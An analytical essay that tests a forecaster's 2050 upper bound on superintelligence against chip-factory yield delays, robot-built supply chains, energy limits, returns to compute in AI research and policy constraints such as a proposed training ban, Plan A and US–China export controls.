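A newly finished chip factory has a low yield, the percentage of chips that function. A setting changed at step 50 may cause a defect at step 350, and some defects appear only when the factory runs a thousand wafers a day. Nobody can simulate all these interactions accurately, so engineers have to make wafers, study the failures, change the settings and try again. New leading-edge processes have historically needed one to two years of this. AI could analyse each batch of wafers much faster, but it would still have to wait for the factory to make them.

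Other waiting times have little to do with intelligence. Concrete takes about a month to reach full strength. Companies run new equipment for weeks or months before relying on it, because some faults appear only with time. A robot technician would need months of testing before anyone let it repair a $300 million machine, since the wrong seal could cause enormous losses.

The engineer concludes that AI able to do all office work at ten times human speed would raise the growth of leading-edge chip capacity from 14% a year to only 17–18%, even with capable humanoid robots. At 18% a year, a thousandfold increase takes about 41 years, which would move Nesov's bound to around 2081.

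That estimate is too pessimistic for the 2040s. The engineer calls it a guess and applies it to the two or three years after general AI arrives, while Nesov's ten doublings start at least five years after that. The post also considers robots mainly as technicians in existing chip factories, which are already highly automated. Robots would make a much larger difference by building more factories, including the ones that make mirrors, lasers and EUV machines. The waiting times are better evidence, since they would apply to robots too.

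### Whether robots could copy the chip industry

A thousand times the 700 EUV machines expected by 2030 would be 700,000. They would weigh about 126 million tonnes, or about 5% of the 2.5 billion tonnes of iron ore mined every year, so materials for the machines are not the obstacle. But if the number of machines doubled every year, half of them would have to be built in the last year. Each machine needs 18 mirrors, so that year's production would require over six million of the most precise mirrors in the world, compared with about 2,000 for the 110 machines ASML may ship in 2028.

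The waiting times for chip factories could fit within this growth in the same way as the time needed to build mines. By the engineer's figures, a new chip factory needs two to five years to reach full output, even with some help from AI planning. If industry doubled yearly, robots would have to start building for four times the present demand with a two-year wait, or 32 times with a five-year wait. Building so far ahead might be too expensive, in which case chip production would have to double more slowly.

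Robots could probably shorten the wait by building the same factory over and over. New processes need one to two years of work on yield, but Nesov's argument doesn't require any new processes after the 2030s. Once one factory works well, a close copy should need fewer adjustments, and every copy would produce data from which AI could learn to set up the next one. The engineer's test for this kind of optimism is whether AI can help ASML go from about 65 EUV machines a year to more than 200 within two years, which would be strong evidence that the limits are mainly organisational.

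Making the first copy would be much harder. Forethought notes that individual specialists hold much of the knowledge behind advanced chips and pass it on to apprentices. AI companies don't employ these people and have little data on what they do. Slow-learning AI would have to learn the skills of thousands of suppliers, with several rounds of training for each, and test its attempts on real mirrors and wafers. It would have to do this before extra compute had sped up the training loop.

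Nesov's schedule gives the robots only until the end of the three- to five-year conversion period to master the chip supply chain. If they needed another five years, the bound would move to 2055. If the waiting times also stretched each doubling of chip production to two years, the bound would move to 2065.

A delay at the start seems more likely than permanently slow doublings, because robots that have built one complete supply chain can use the same knowledge to build the next. People could also keep running the existing chip industry while they teach the robots. But nobody has copied ASML's supply chain, so Nesov can't be certain of the timing.

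### Making older chips in huge numbers

If robots could not make EUV machines, they might make older kinds of chip that don't need them. Simpler machines print these chips, more companies know how to build those machines, and factories already make the chips in large quantities. The older chips are slower, but robots could make up for this by producing far more of them.

The main drawback of using older chips would be their energy use. If computation per watt improves by 40% a year, chips from seven years earlier need about ten times as much power for the same work. A thousandfold increase from 200 GW would then take 2,000 TW instead of 200 TW. Supplying that much solar power would require panels on a third of all land. At that scale, Binder's solar design would need nearly 1.8 billion tonnes of copper, more than known reserves, so industry would have to use aluminium instead. Nuclear plants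 could avoid using so much land, but their waste heat would warm the planet by more than 1 °C.

Energy supply would also have to double about three more times, which adds about three years if each doubling takes one year. Passing data between so many chips would slow the AI models down. The older factories still need clean air, pure silicon and long sequences of exact steps, so robots would avoid only the most difficult part of the supply chain.

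A smaller increase might be easier to reach this way. A hundred times more compute on these chips would take about 200 TW, as much power as a thousandfold increase on modern chips. The training loop would then be a hundred times faster instead of a thousand.

### The chip production feedback loop

Nesov relies on a process that Forethought calls the chip production feedback loop. AI and robots build chip factories, the factories make more chips, and the chips train more and better AI, which designs better robots to build more factories. The loop includes mining and transporting the materials and running the finished factories.

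Forethought gives about an 80% chance that this loop would accelerate on its own, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. Production could grow at a steady rate even without better technology, so any improvement in the robots would speed up growth. Scarce materials would slow it down, but in the past, innovation has more than made up for shortages. If better software and chip designs also contributed, Forethought would raise the chance to about 90%.

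Nesov needs less than this, since steady yearly doublings would be enough for his date. But Forethought's argument assumes that robots can already do all the work. It supports continued growth once robots have learned to build chip factories, but doesn't show how soon they could learn.

Davidson and colleagues estimate that chip production could grow about 100,000-fold on Earth before energy ran out. They assume that AI's share of electricity rises a hundredfold, to 10–30%, and that solar power supplies 3,000 times present energy use. If solar supplied Binder's 6 PW instead of their larger figure, AI's share would be 600 to 1,800 TW. That is 3,000 to 9,000 times a starting stock of 200 GW, but only 600 to 1,800 times a starting stock of 1 TW. In the second case, the last doubling might require chips somewhat more efficient than today's.

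## Whether a thousand times more computing power would bring superintelligence

The last technical step in Nesov's argument is that more computing power would lead to the missing breakthrough. *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* argues that a thousand times more compute would make each training loop a thousand times faster, so centuries of AI research, including the breakthrough, would fit into a few years.

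A company with a thousand times more chips could try to train one model a thousand times faster or train a thousand models at once. Nesov describes faster training, but the way training works makes a speed-up that large very unlikely. His argument therefore has to rely mainly on running more experiments at the same time.

### Training one model faster

Training a model takes a long series of updates. In each one, the model processes a batch of text, and the chips work out how to change its weights so that it would have predicted that text better. The next update starts from the changed weights, so it can't begin until the previous one has finished.

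With more chips, a company can use larger batches and make fewer updates. This helps until the batch is large enough to show fairly accurately which way the weights should move, a point known as the critical batch size. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, use this approximation:

progress per update = greatest possible progress ÷ (1 + critical batch size ÷ batch size)

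At the critical batch size, each update makes half the greatest possible progress. With a batch a thousand times larger, each update makes 99.9% of that progress. So if a company already trains at the critical size, using a batch a thousand times larger only halves the number of updates it needs.

*How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) finds that the critical batch size grows with the amount of training text but hardly at all with model size. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) finds a similar limit in reinforcement learning. Larger batches reduced the number of updates needed as expected up to 1,024 prompts, but the benefit weakened at 2,048 and 4,096.

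A shortage of text makes extra chips even harder to use. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports that small models trained many times on the same billion tokens learned best with smaller batches than usual. Training with a small batch on a few chips could produce a better model than training with a large batch on many chips, even in the same amount of time. Nesov expects companies to repeat their training text, so this may apply to leading models too.

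A company can also divide the arithmetic within each update among more chips, but the chips then have to exchange results. Even on a fast network, a message takes about a millionth of a second. The basic operation in training is multiplying two tables of numbers, and on Nvidia's A100 chip this takes at least 4.5 millionths of a second, however small the tables. In 2024 these delays hardly mattered, because a typical multiplication took one to ten thousandths of a second. They matter more for larger models, which need more updates and have more layers that must run one after another.

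Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that, with most 2024 technology, chips would start to lose a lot of time waiting for data in a three-month training run of more than 10²⁸ FLOP. Better connections between chips could raise that threshold to about 10³⁰ FLOP. Beyond about 10³¹ FLOP, no number of chips could finish the run in three months.

Their assumptions also imply a minimum time for smaller runs. The number of updates grows as the cube root of training compute, and the number of layers grows roughly as its seventh root, so the minimum time grows nearly as its square root. For Nesov's projected 2031 run of 2.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, the minimum is about two weeks. A two-month run could therefore become about four times faster, far short of a thousand times.

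This is a rough figure for 2024 hardware. If engineers cut the delays tenfold, the minimum would fall to about a day and a half. Wider models with fewer layers would also help, as would training methods that make good use of larger batches, but nobody knows how well either would work for leading models. Teaching one new skill to an existing model is quicker because it doesn't repeat all of pretraining, but the model still can't learn from a task until it has finished attempting it.

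### Running many experiments at once

AI researchers could search for a new learning method by testing a thousand ideas at the same time, each on its own share of the chips, instead of waiting for one very fast training run.

Some of that work would be duplicated. Economists often assume that the speed of progress is proportional to research effort raised to the power λ, where λ is 1 if no work is duplicated and lower if some is. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, calls λ the "stepping-on-toes" parameter. If λ were 0.7, a thousand times more research would make progress only 126 times faster. Copies of one AI model might duplicate work more than people do, because they would tend to have the same ideas, but they could read each other's results immediately, which would help them avoid duplication.

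Other experiments have to run in sequence because each depends on the result of the last. At the old pace, a century of research fits 600 two-month rounds of such experiments. If each round still took at least two weeks, all 600 would take at least 23 years, whereas a full thousandfold speed-up would finish them in five weeks.

Small experiments avoid most of this wait. By the same scaling as before, a run of 10²³ FLOP could in principle finish in under half an hour. Research could move very quickly if researchers can tell from small models which ideas will work in large ones. It would be much slower if the missing method, like the Transformer, shows its full value only in large models.

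### A worked example

Suppose research speed grows as compute to the power a. If a is 1, doubling compute doubles research speed. If a is 0.5, doubling research speed takes four times as much compute.

Now let compute double every year for ten years. The total research done in that time, measured in years at the starting pace, is

(2^(10a) − 1) ÷ (a × ln 2)

Suppose also that the missing breakthrough takes 100 of these research years on average and, until it comes, is equally likely to come at any moment. The chance of still lacking it after R research years is then e^(−R/100).

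| Value of a | Research speed after ten years | Total research, in years at the starting pace | Chance of still lacking the breakthrough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 times | about 1,480 | below one in a million |
| 0.5 | 32 times | 89 | 41% |
| 0.3 | 8 times | 34 | 71% |

These values of a are illustrative, and so is the average of 100 years. Nobody has measured either one.

If a is 1, Nesov's argument has a wide margin for error, because even eight doublings would leave only a 2.5% chance of no breakthrough. If a is 0.5, ten doublings would probably be enough, but "certainly by 2050" would be far too strong.

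Energy and land could stop compute from growing much beyond a thousandfold. Research would then continue at a constant pace, 32 times the original with a = 0.5 or 8 times with a = 0.3. A 95% chance of success takes about 300 research years. If compute began doubling in 2040, research would reach that total in about 2057 with a = 0.5 and in about 2083 with a = 0.3.

The average could also be much longer than 100 years. If it were 1,000, there would be a 23% chance of no breakthrough by 2050 even with a = 1. The robot route is needed only if nobody has found the method by 2040, and failing for that long would be evidence that the method is hard to find.

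### Evidence on the returns to compute

Economists have studied the related question of how far research labour can replace compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over those years, and the estimate is based on how strongly the companies responded by using more compute per employee. If σ is below 1, the scarcer input limits research.

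Two versions of the calculation gave opposite answers. Counting raw compute gave a σ of 2.58, so labour could easily replace compute. Counting near-frontier experiments, those close in size to the largest training runs, gave a σ of about zero, which means adding researchers without adding experiments would achieve nothing.

Nesov's scenario increases both inputs, because the new chips also run the AI researchers. In the raw-compute version, a thousand times more of both gives a thousand times more research effort, whatever σ is. Duplicated work is then the main reason a would be below 1.

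In the near-frontier version, *a* depends on how companies use the chips. If they make training runs a thousand times larger, they can run no more near-frontier experiments than before, and *a* is zero. If they keep the runs the same size, they can do a thousand times as many. If they split the growth evenly, with 32 times as many runs, each 32 times larger, *a* is 0.5. Duplication with a λ of 0.6 would lower that to 0.3. The example's values are therefore possible, but this doesn't show which is likely.

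Whitfill and Wu's data can't settle the matter. They had only 27 observations and estimated many of the figures themselves. They also assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. As they acknowledge, this amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, calls their findings inconclusive. It also cites an estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and experiments used the rest. This estimate is hard to reconcile with the one-third ratio unless the two sources define research compute very differently.

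Tom Davidson had already argued against the near-frontier version in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Over the previous decade, training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments. He reasons that if such experiments were essential, progress in algorithms should have slowed, but it didn't. This is a good argument, but scale dependence weakens it, because larger models may have kept progress going by making new ideas effective even as large experiments became scarcer.

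Davidson mainly examines how fast software could improve with compute held fixed. Using economists' estimates of σ from other industries, he calculates that an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make progress only 2 to 100 times faster. He considers a limit below tenfold implausible, because such researchers could design better experiments, stop failing ones early and improve every part of the software. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers guessed that progress would be six times faster if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one.

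These limits also depend on the weight of compute in research, which Davidson sets at one half. With that weight and an estimate of σ from American manufacturing, he gets a limit of about 6. The same formula would give 32 if the weight were a quarter and 2 if it were three quarters.

A shortage of compute is a serious problem for a software-only intelligence explosion, but robots would relieve it. If research can go at most 6 times faster on existing chips, a thousand times more chips should raise the limit to about 6,000 times faster, less whatever is lost to duplicated work. The more a shortage of compute limits research today, the more the robots' chips would help.

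People could still slow research down if AI couldn't do every part of it. By Tadepalli's formula, if people had to do 5% of research tasks, research could go at most about 2,000 times faster than with people alone, assuming a σ of 0.61 between tasks. With the σ of 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti estimate for the whole economy, the limit would be 72 times. Nesov's AI can learn any job, so the human share should keep shrinking, but a few tasks that AI still couldn't do could greatly reduce what the extra chips achieve.

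### Feedback between research and industry

A 2026 paper by Davidson and co-authors analyses research sectors that speed each other up, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* applies its method to AI. The method uses a table like the one for machines and power plants. Each entry gives the percentage by which 1% more of one thing, such as chips, speeds up the growth of another, such as algorithm quality. Progress accelerates without outside help if the table's largest eigenvalue is above 1.

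Software improvements alone seem too weak at present for AI progress to sustain its own acceleration. Each one-point rise in Epoch AI's capability index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. A rough estimate puts the actual gain at about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, though it has been rising.

Robot-run industry would add the chip production loop, which has a strength of 1 by itself if twice as many robots and factories can build twice as much. Any improvement in technology would raise the total strength above 1, so ordinary AI progress would probably accelerate. But the method treats progress as smooth, so it can't show when a new kind of learning will appear.

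Tadepalli collects estimates of how much software improves as research accumulates. Each time cumulative research has doubled, software efficiency has doubled about 0.8 times in computer chess, 1.2 times in computer vision and 1.9 times in language models. Tadepalli's own estimate for AI is 1.07, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52. These figures account for ideas getting harder to find, which the worked example leaves out.

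Suppose all AI research before the robots' chips arrive amounts to ten years at the starting pace. Another 1,480 years at that pace would double the total about seven times. If each doubling of research also doubled algorithmic efficiency, algorithms would become about 150 times more efficient. With a = 0.5 the gain would be about tenfold, and with a = 0.3 about fourfold. The gains could be larger, because better algorithms would speed up research. Still, a thousand years of ordinary research would achieve much less than one might expect unless it produced a breakthrough.

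### Contact with the real world

Research in data centres might not produce superintelligence, however much compute it had. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that AI gets good at what it can practise, and that most important work offers little to practise on. The internet is full of code, so a model can learn programming from programs. For negotiation or running a company, the internet has mostly descriptions and advice. Reed compares learning from these to training a chess program on commentary instead of games.

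More efficient learning wouldn't help if the data didn't exist. Reed doubts that AI could simulate the missing experience, because it couldn't check the simulation against a task it didn't yet understand. Some information, such as what customers will buy, doesn't exist until a product is on sale.

Without real results, AI researchers would have to judge each new model by tests. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Reed points out that software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a widely used coding test. The AI in a data centre could keep raising its scores without getting better at the work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes a similar possibility, in which AI rapidly gets better at improving algorithms while its broader abilities lag behind.

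Reed extends the argument to the breakthrough Nesov has in mind. To tell whether one method of learning on the job is better than another, researchers need to test both on a wide range of real problems.

This is a strong objection to the scenario Reed argues against, in which superintelligence emerges from an isolated data centre within months. It applies much less to Nesov's scenario, because by the 2040s robots would be working in mines and factories and on building sites. Reed also mentions robotics as a way to work on problems that text can't capture.

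The robots would supply a great deal of experience. If companies made 80 million of them in the last year of the conversion period and then doubled production every year, more than a billion would be at work within about three years. Robot makers are thought to need 100 million hours of recorded work now, which a billion robots would produce in six minutes. Robots would also be a good test for a new learning method, since researchers could see whether a robot had mastered an unfamiliar machine by the end of a shift.

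Robots in factories would learn little about elections or diplomacy. AI doing office work could learn more, if its employers shared the results. Some results also take years to appear. A billion robots could test many drugs at once, but a five-year drug trial would still take five years. The need for real-world feedback is therefore more likely to delay AI's mastery of fields where results come slowly than to prevent the discovery of a better learning method.

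### Reaching superintelligence without a breakthrough

A thousand times more compute might produce superintelligence even if nobody found a new method. The simplest way would be to train a much larger model. Forethought roughly equates a thousandfold increase in effective compute with the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more chips. One more such jump could be enough, depending on how capable models already were.

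Training such a model would be difficult. A run a thousand times larger than Nesov's 2031 run would take at least a year on 2024 hardware, by the same scaling as before. It would also need about 32 times as much training data, under the usual rule for balancing data and model size. Companies couldn't get the full benefit of both a larger model and more experiments, because the same chips can't do both at once.

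Shorter training rounds offer another way. Suppose slow-learning AI needs 30 rounds of training to match someone who has spent five years mastering a new field. Training would also take five years at two months a round, but just over a year at two weeks a round, and two days at the hour and a half a round that Nesov's thousandfold speed-up implies. Every copy of the AI would then have the skill.

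The figure of 30 is made up, but the comparison shows that "slow-learning" is a matter of degree. AI that could master any field in a year, reason hundreds of times faster than a person and run in enormous numbers might already be far better than the best humans at invention. Building it would require faster training and enough practice data, but not a lucky discovery.

### Whether there is a better method to find

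More research can find a better learning method only if one exists, and the human brain is good evidence that one does, since people learn deep skills while they work. Forethought estimates that a person's learning takes about 10²⁴ FLOP, while the first AI to match top human experts might take 10²⁹ FLOP to train. On those figures, the brain learns about 100,000 times more efficiently. The 150-fold gain from ordinary research in the earlier calculation would not close that gap.

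The brain doesn't show how hard its method would be to discover, or how well that method would run on chips. Repeating evolution's search could take far more computation than even a thousandfold expansion would provide. In that case, AI researchers would have to find a shortcut, perhaps by studying brains or inventing a different method that works as well.

Human learning is also evidence only that human-level efficiency is possible. Forethought guesses, with very wide uncertainty, that software could become ten million times more efficient than the brain. Such gains would come from the software-only intelligence explosion that Nesov expects.

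Based on recent trends, Tadepalli finds such an explosion plausible but uncertain. With compute and the number of human researchers held fixed, it would require AI to take over the remaining research tasks and increase the work done per chip, both quickly enough. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations, but Tadepalli warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion. The simulations leave out limits on compute for training and experiments.

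By that stage, though, superintelligence might not require an intelligence explosion. An AI that learned as efficiently as a person would think hundreds of times faster, and its copies could share whatever any of them learned. With a thousand times more chips already built, companies could run vast numbers of copies at once.

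## Laws, trade restrictions and war

Nesov's date holds only if nobody stops the expansion or delays it for long. Governments could unintentionally slow it by making companies wait for permits. They could also limit how much compute anyone may use for AI, or let robots and chips multiply but forbid companies to build superintelligence. Trade disputes and war could cause unplanned delays.

### Permits and safety rules

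If regulators delay the first useful robots by two years, the bound moves from 2050 to 2052. A delay that recurs with every new factory moves it further. In the simple economy of machines and power plants described earlier, industry doubled every 14 months if new capital took half a year to enter service. If finished factories stood idle for another year until inspectors approved them, each doubling would take 19 months, and ten doublings would take 16 years instead of 11.

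A year's wait before construction does much less harm, because an empty site ties up little capital and companies can apply for many sites in advance. But in the tenth doubling the authorities would have to approve about 500 times as many mines, power lines and data centres as in the first. If they approved only as many each year as in the first year, growth would stop compounding, and a thousandfold expansion would take about a thousand years. Officials could use AI to review applications, but reviews would be harder to speed up where the law requires a person to read each application or gives neighbours months to object.

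Robot safety law could cause a similar problem. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, requires an independent body to assess machines in which self-learning software performs a safety function, such as stopping an arm before it hits someone. If every newly trained model needed a fresh assessment, robots could start new jobs only as fast as assessors approved the models. Companies could avoid some of this by building factories that people never enter, since most safety rules exist to protect workers.

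Governments might also want to restrict robots for national security reasons. Researchers at the think tank RAND studied what could go wrong if general AI controlled agile, dexterous robots. They found no straightforward regulation that would effectively limit the risky combinations of AI and robots without drawbacks elsewhere.

### A ban on large training runs

The most detailed proposal for stopping AI progress comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress, potentially for decades.

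| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | Free |
| Keeping more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, together | Only in monitored facilities |
| Research that could lead to superintelligence or undermine the treaty | Banned |

The proposed treaty would ban training above a threshold that is less than a thousandth of the compute Nesov estimates for a leading run in 2026. If countries adopted it before general AI existed, it would block the first step of his argument, because he expects general AI to come from models much larger than the treaty allows. The upper bound would move later by as long as the treaty lasted, and the treaty has no end date.

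The treaty would be less effective if it were signed after general AI arrived. Scher and colleagues note that governments would then have to control how people run existing models as well as how they train new ones. Robots could perhaps keep working with the skills they already had. But the treaty would still severely limit slow-learning AI, which needs a training run for each deep new skill.

The ban on research is meant to keep better algorithms from making the limit on compute useless. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. After ten years at that rate, a training run at the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what now takes 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP, far more than any company used in 2026. The danger is smaller if many improvements work only at large scale. With compute held fixed, efficiency was found to double more slowly, every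 13 months, which would bring a 600-fold gain in ten years. A run at the limit would then be equivalent to one using about half the compute of a leading run in 2026.

Inspectors would trace existing chips, watch new ones leave the factory and interview researchers. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned research. The coalition would start with export controls and sanctions against countries that refused to join, and could then disrupt their projects by other means.

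All this would need the support of both the United States and China. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but others continued, someone would probably catch up within a couple of years. They acknowledge that neither government is worried enough to sign an agreement.

### Plan A

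In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a small group of forecasters, published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040 while robots and compute keep growing. The group calls it Plan A because it is a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the agreement.

The two governments don't trust each other, so the plan depends on inspection. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author wrote a little of the scenario, the governments would take joint control of the supply of new chips. They would then trace existing chips through customer records and the electricity that large data centres use, and move them to sites that both sides can audit. The AI Futures Project estimates that the governments could find 98.5% of all chips. A country that hid the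 other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion with them.

The two governments would jointly raise the permitted level of AI from the early 2030s, then pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts. They would use AI at that level to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

Industry would meanwhile grow very fast inside special economic zones. Production of robots and compute could at most quadruple each year, according to the limits quoted in *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on LessWrong. That is two doublings a year, twice Nesov's pace. In 2032 the United States could have 80 million robots and the equivalent of 5 billion H100s, over 300 times as many H100s as the world had in January 2026. Companies would want more robots than the limit allowed, so a permit for one would cost about $200,000. If Binder's $30,000 robot also needed a permit,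 it would take ten and a half months to pay for itself instead of six weeks.

Even so, growth on this scale would transform society. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that the economy would roughly double every year and only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s.

Superintelligence could be feasible long before anyone builds it. In the Plan A scenario, companies could have built it in 2030, but governments make them wait ten years. The delay could be much longer, and Astral Codex Ten says people should accept one lasting until 2100 if trustworthy AI systems advise it. In that case, Nesov could be right that superintelligence will be feasible by 2050, but his outer limit of 2060 for takeoff would be wrong by decades.

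The agreement might also delay feasibility. In Nesov's slow scenario, someone still has to discover a better learning method, and the new chips help only if researchers are allowed to use them to look for it. Under Plan A, companies would have to publish their algorithms, and a consortium of governments would decide which were too dangerous to use. In 2050, there might be enough chips for a thousand years of research while governments still forbade some of it.

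### If an agreement collapses

According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A is likely to fail if it goes on too long. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but Russia suspended its participation in the last one in 2023, and it expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran held for barely two years. An almost complete halt, which the AI Futures Project calls Plan S, might last no longer. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, even a well-run Plan S could plausibly collapse within a decade or so.

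If Plan A collapsed, superintelligence could follow very quickly. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* compares the accumulating chips to dry wood stacked inside a city while a fire burns outside the gates. Compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster, so one that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

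The plan relies on Mutually Assured Compute Destruction. The United States would put its data centres in Mongolia, where China could easily destroy them, and China would put its own in Canada. Chips would stop working unless they received regular encrypted messages from the rival country. If either side cheated, the other could destroy its compute.

Forethought mainly doubts whether a government would really punish a country that cheated. If China attacked American data centres, it would lose its own in return. It would also have to destroy American chip factories and robots, or the robots would soon rebuild everything. Together these targets would make up most of the physical economy. The wish to avoid retaliation, which makes nuclear deterrence work, would here discourage a government from punishing a cheat, and a few days of hesitation could be too long.

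Forethought leans towards the opposite policy, at least at first, in which governments would stop building chip factories and let software improve slowly. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement guesses that strict limits on the supply of chips might bring a delay of 15 to 30 years, even if research on algorithms continued. Under either policy, robot mass production could not lead to superintelligence, because robots could not be used to expand the supply of compute. Superintelligence might still come from better software, but Nesov's calculation would no longer give an upper bound on when it arrives.

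### Policy at the end of 2026

No government has adopted anything like these plans. In June 2026 an American executive order set up a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly does not require a licence. But in the same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks, and OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice.

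A 30-day review before release has little effect on Nesov's date, because companies can keep training and using models internally. A review after every round of the training loop would have a much larger effect. The century of research that Nesov hopes to fit into five weeks consists of about 600 rounds, so 30-day reviews would stretch it to about 50 years, however many chips the robots made.

In November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). This is a request to negotiate, which is still far from a limit on compute.

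Opinion could change quickly after a frightening accident. *Plan A by AI 2040* doesn't find the arguments against a deal obviously stronger than those made in the late 1940s against limiting nuclear weapons, though a nuclear deal took a long time. The reviewer expects the limit on robots to be the hardest part to negotiate. A limit per person would reduce China's lead, while the United States would object to limits based on how many robots each country already had. The two sides would also have to agree on what counts as a robot.

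### Trade restrictions on robots

While cooperation remains a proposal, the United States and China are already restricting trade in robots. In July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission, the American telecommunications regulator, banned imports of new foreign-made humanoids, according to ABC News' *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026). CBS News' *Humanoid robot imports banned as U.S. targets Chinese products* (2026) reports that the ban also covers power inverters. Inverters convert the current from solar panels into the kind the grid uses, so a shortage could also slow the growth of energy supply.

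*FCC Bans Import of Chinese-Made Humanoid Robots, Targeting China's Dominance in Market* (2026) reports that China has about 85% of the humanoid market and suggests that the US import ban is unlikely to hold back Chinese robot makers. They have a large home market and can export elsewhere. American makers gain protection from cheaper competitors, but they can barely build a competitive robot without Chinese parts, as Stan (2026) points out in *China threatens retaliation over the US robot ban*.

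China threatened "resolute" retaliation, and in November it announced export controls of its own. From 29 December, companies will need a licence to export certain legged robots, such as heavy robot dogs. A robot needs a licence if, for example, it weighs at least 80 kilograms with its battery, has a range of 15 kilometres or works at minus 30 °C (Stan, 2026, *China robot export controls reach legged robots, joints and AI tools*). The controls also cover powerful joints made for such robots.

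The hardware rule exempts most humanoids because it leaves out robots with one or two legs unless they can join up into a controlled machine. The rules on software and know-how are broader, applying to every kind of legged robot and covering operating systems, simulation tools and systems for training robot AI. TechNode's *China introduces export controls on certain robots and related technology* (2026) confirms that they include technology for dexterous hands. Foreign companies could therefore still buy Chinese humanoids but would find it harder to learn how to make them. For Nesov's argument, this know-how matters more than the finished robots, since the aim is to build robots that build robots.

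China could do more damage by withholding the rare earths in robot magnets, since it supplies most of them. In October 2025 it announced export controls that covered even products with traces of Chinese rare earths. Baskaran (2025), in *China’s New Rare Earth and Magnet Restrictions Threaten U.S. Defense Supply Chains*, warned of risks to American weapons and chip production. According to China Money Network's *China’s Dominance in Robotics Industry Raises Supply Chain Concerns* (2026), China has suspended the controls until January 2027, but its magnet exports have fallen 21%. The article promotes a North American rare-earth company, which has an interest in making the danger sound serious, but its estimate that each humanoid contains about 30 magnet-driven motors shows how exposed robot makers are.

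### Rivalry and separate supply chains

Rivalry could speed up the expansion, since countries that fear falling behind would reinvest more of what their robots make. Export controls also give each side a reason to learn to make what the other withholds.

But separate supply chains are smaller, and at first each one lacks something. Being smaller causes little delay. If the world split into two equal halves and each half's industry doubled every year, each would reach any given size one year later than a united world growing at the same rate. A bloc with a fifth of the world's industry would be a little over two years behind.

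The missing parts would cause longer delays. Western companies would need their own sources of reducers, magnets and cheap motors. These are ordinary industrial products, so a determined government could probably have new factories running within a few years, although mines take longer.

China's problem is harder. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, although Forethought notes that Nvidia has successfully lobbied to remove controls on its chips. Even if China could buy chips, it would still need to make them in growing numbers, and ASML can't sell it EUV machines. If China couldn't make enough advanced chips, it could mass-produce older ones, which need much more power.

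China is best placed to multiply robots but has trouble making leading chips, and the countries that make those chips depend on China for robot parts. Nesov's conversion period of three to five years seems too short for either side to fill its gap and expand at the same time. If both succeeded, the world would have two complete supply chains, and a failure in one would no longer stop the expansion.

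### Taiwan and war

Most leading chips come from TSMC's factories in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. A blockade could stop those factories without destroying them, because Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel. Existing data centres would keep running, but companies couldn't expand them much or replace all the chips that wore out.

If Taiwan's chip factories were lost before the robots had learned to make chips, replacing them elsewhere would move the bound to between 2052 and 2055, based on the earlier estimate that a new chip factory takes two to five years to reach full output. The delay could be longer, since every country would be ordering the same machines from ASML at once. Losing ASML or its mirror supplier, Zeiss, would be worse. Chipmakers could keep using their existing EUV machines, but nobody else knows how to build more.

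The same war would delay the bound less if it came later, because once robots had built chip factories in many places, the surviving robots could copy themselves. If the war destroyed a share d of all industry, recovery would take log₂(1/(1 − d)) doublings.

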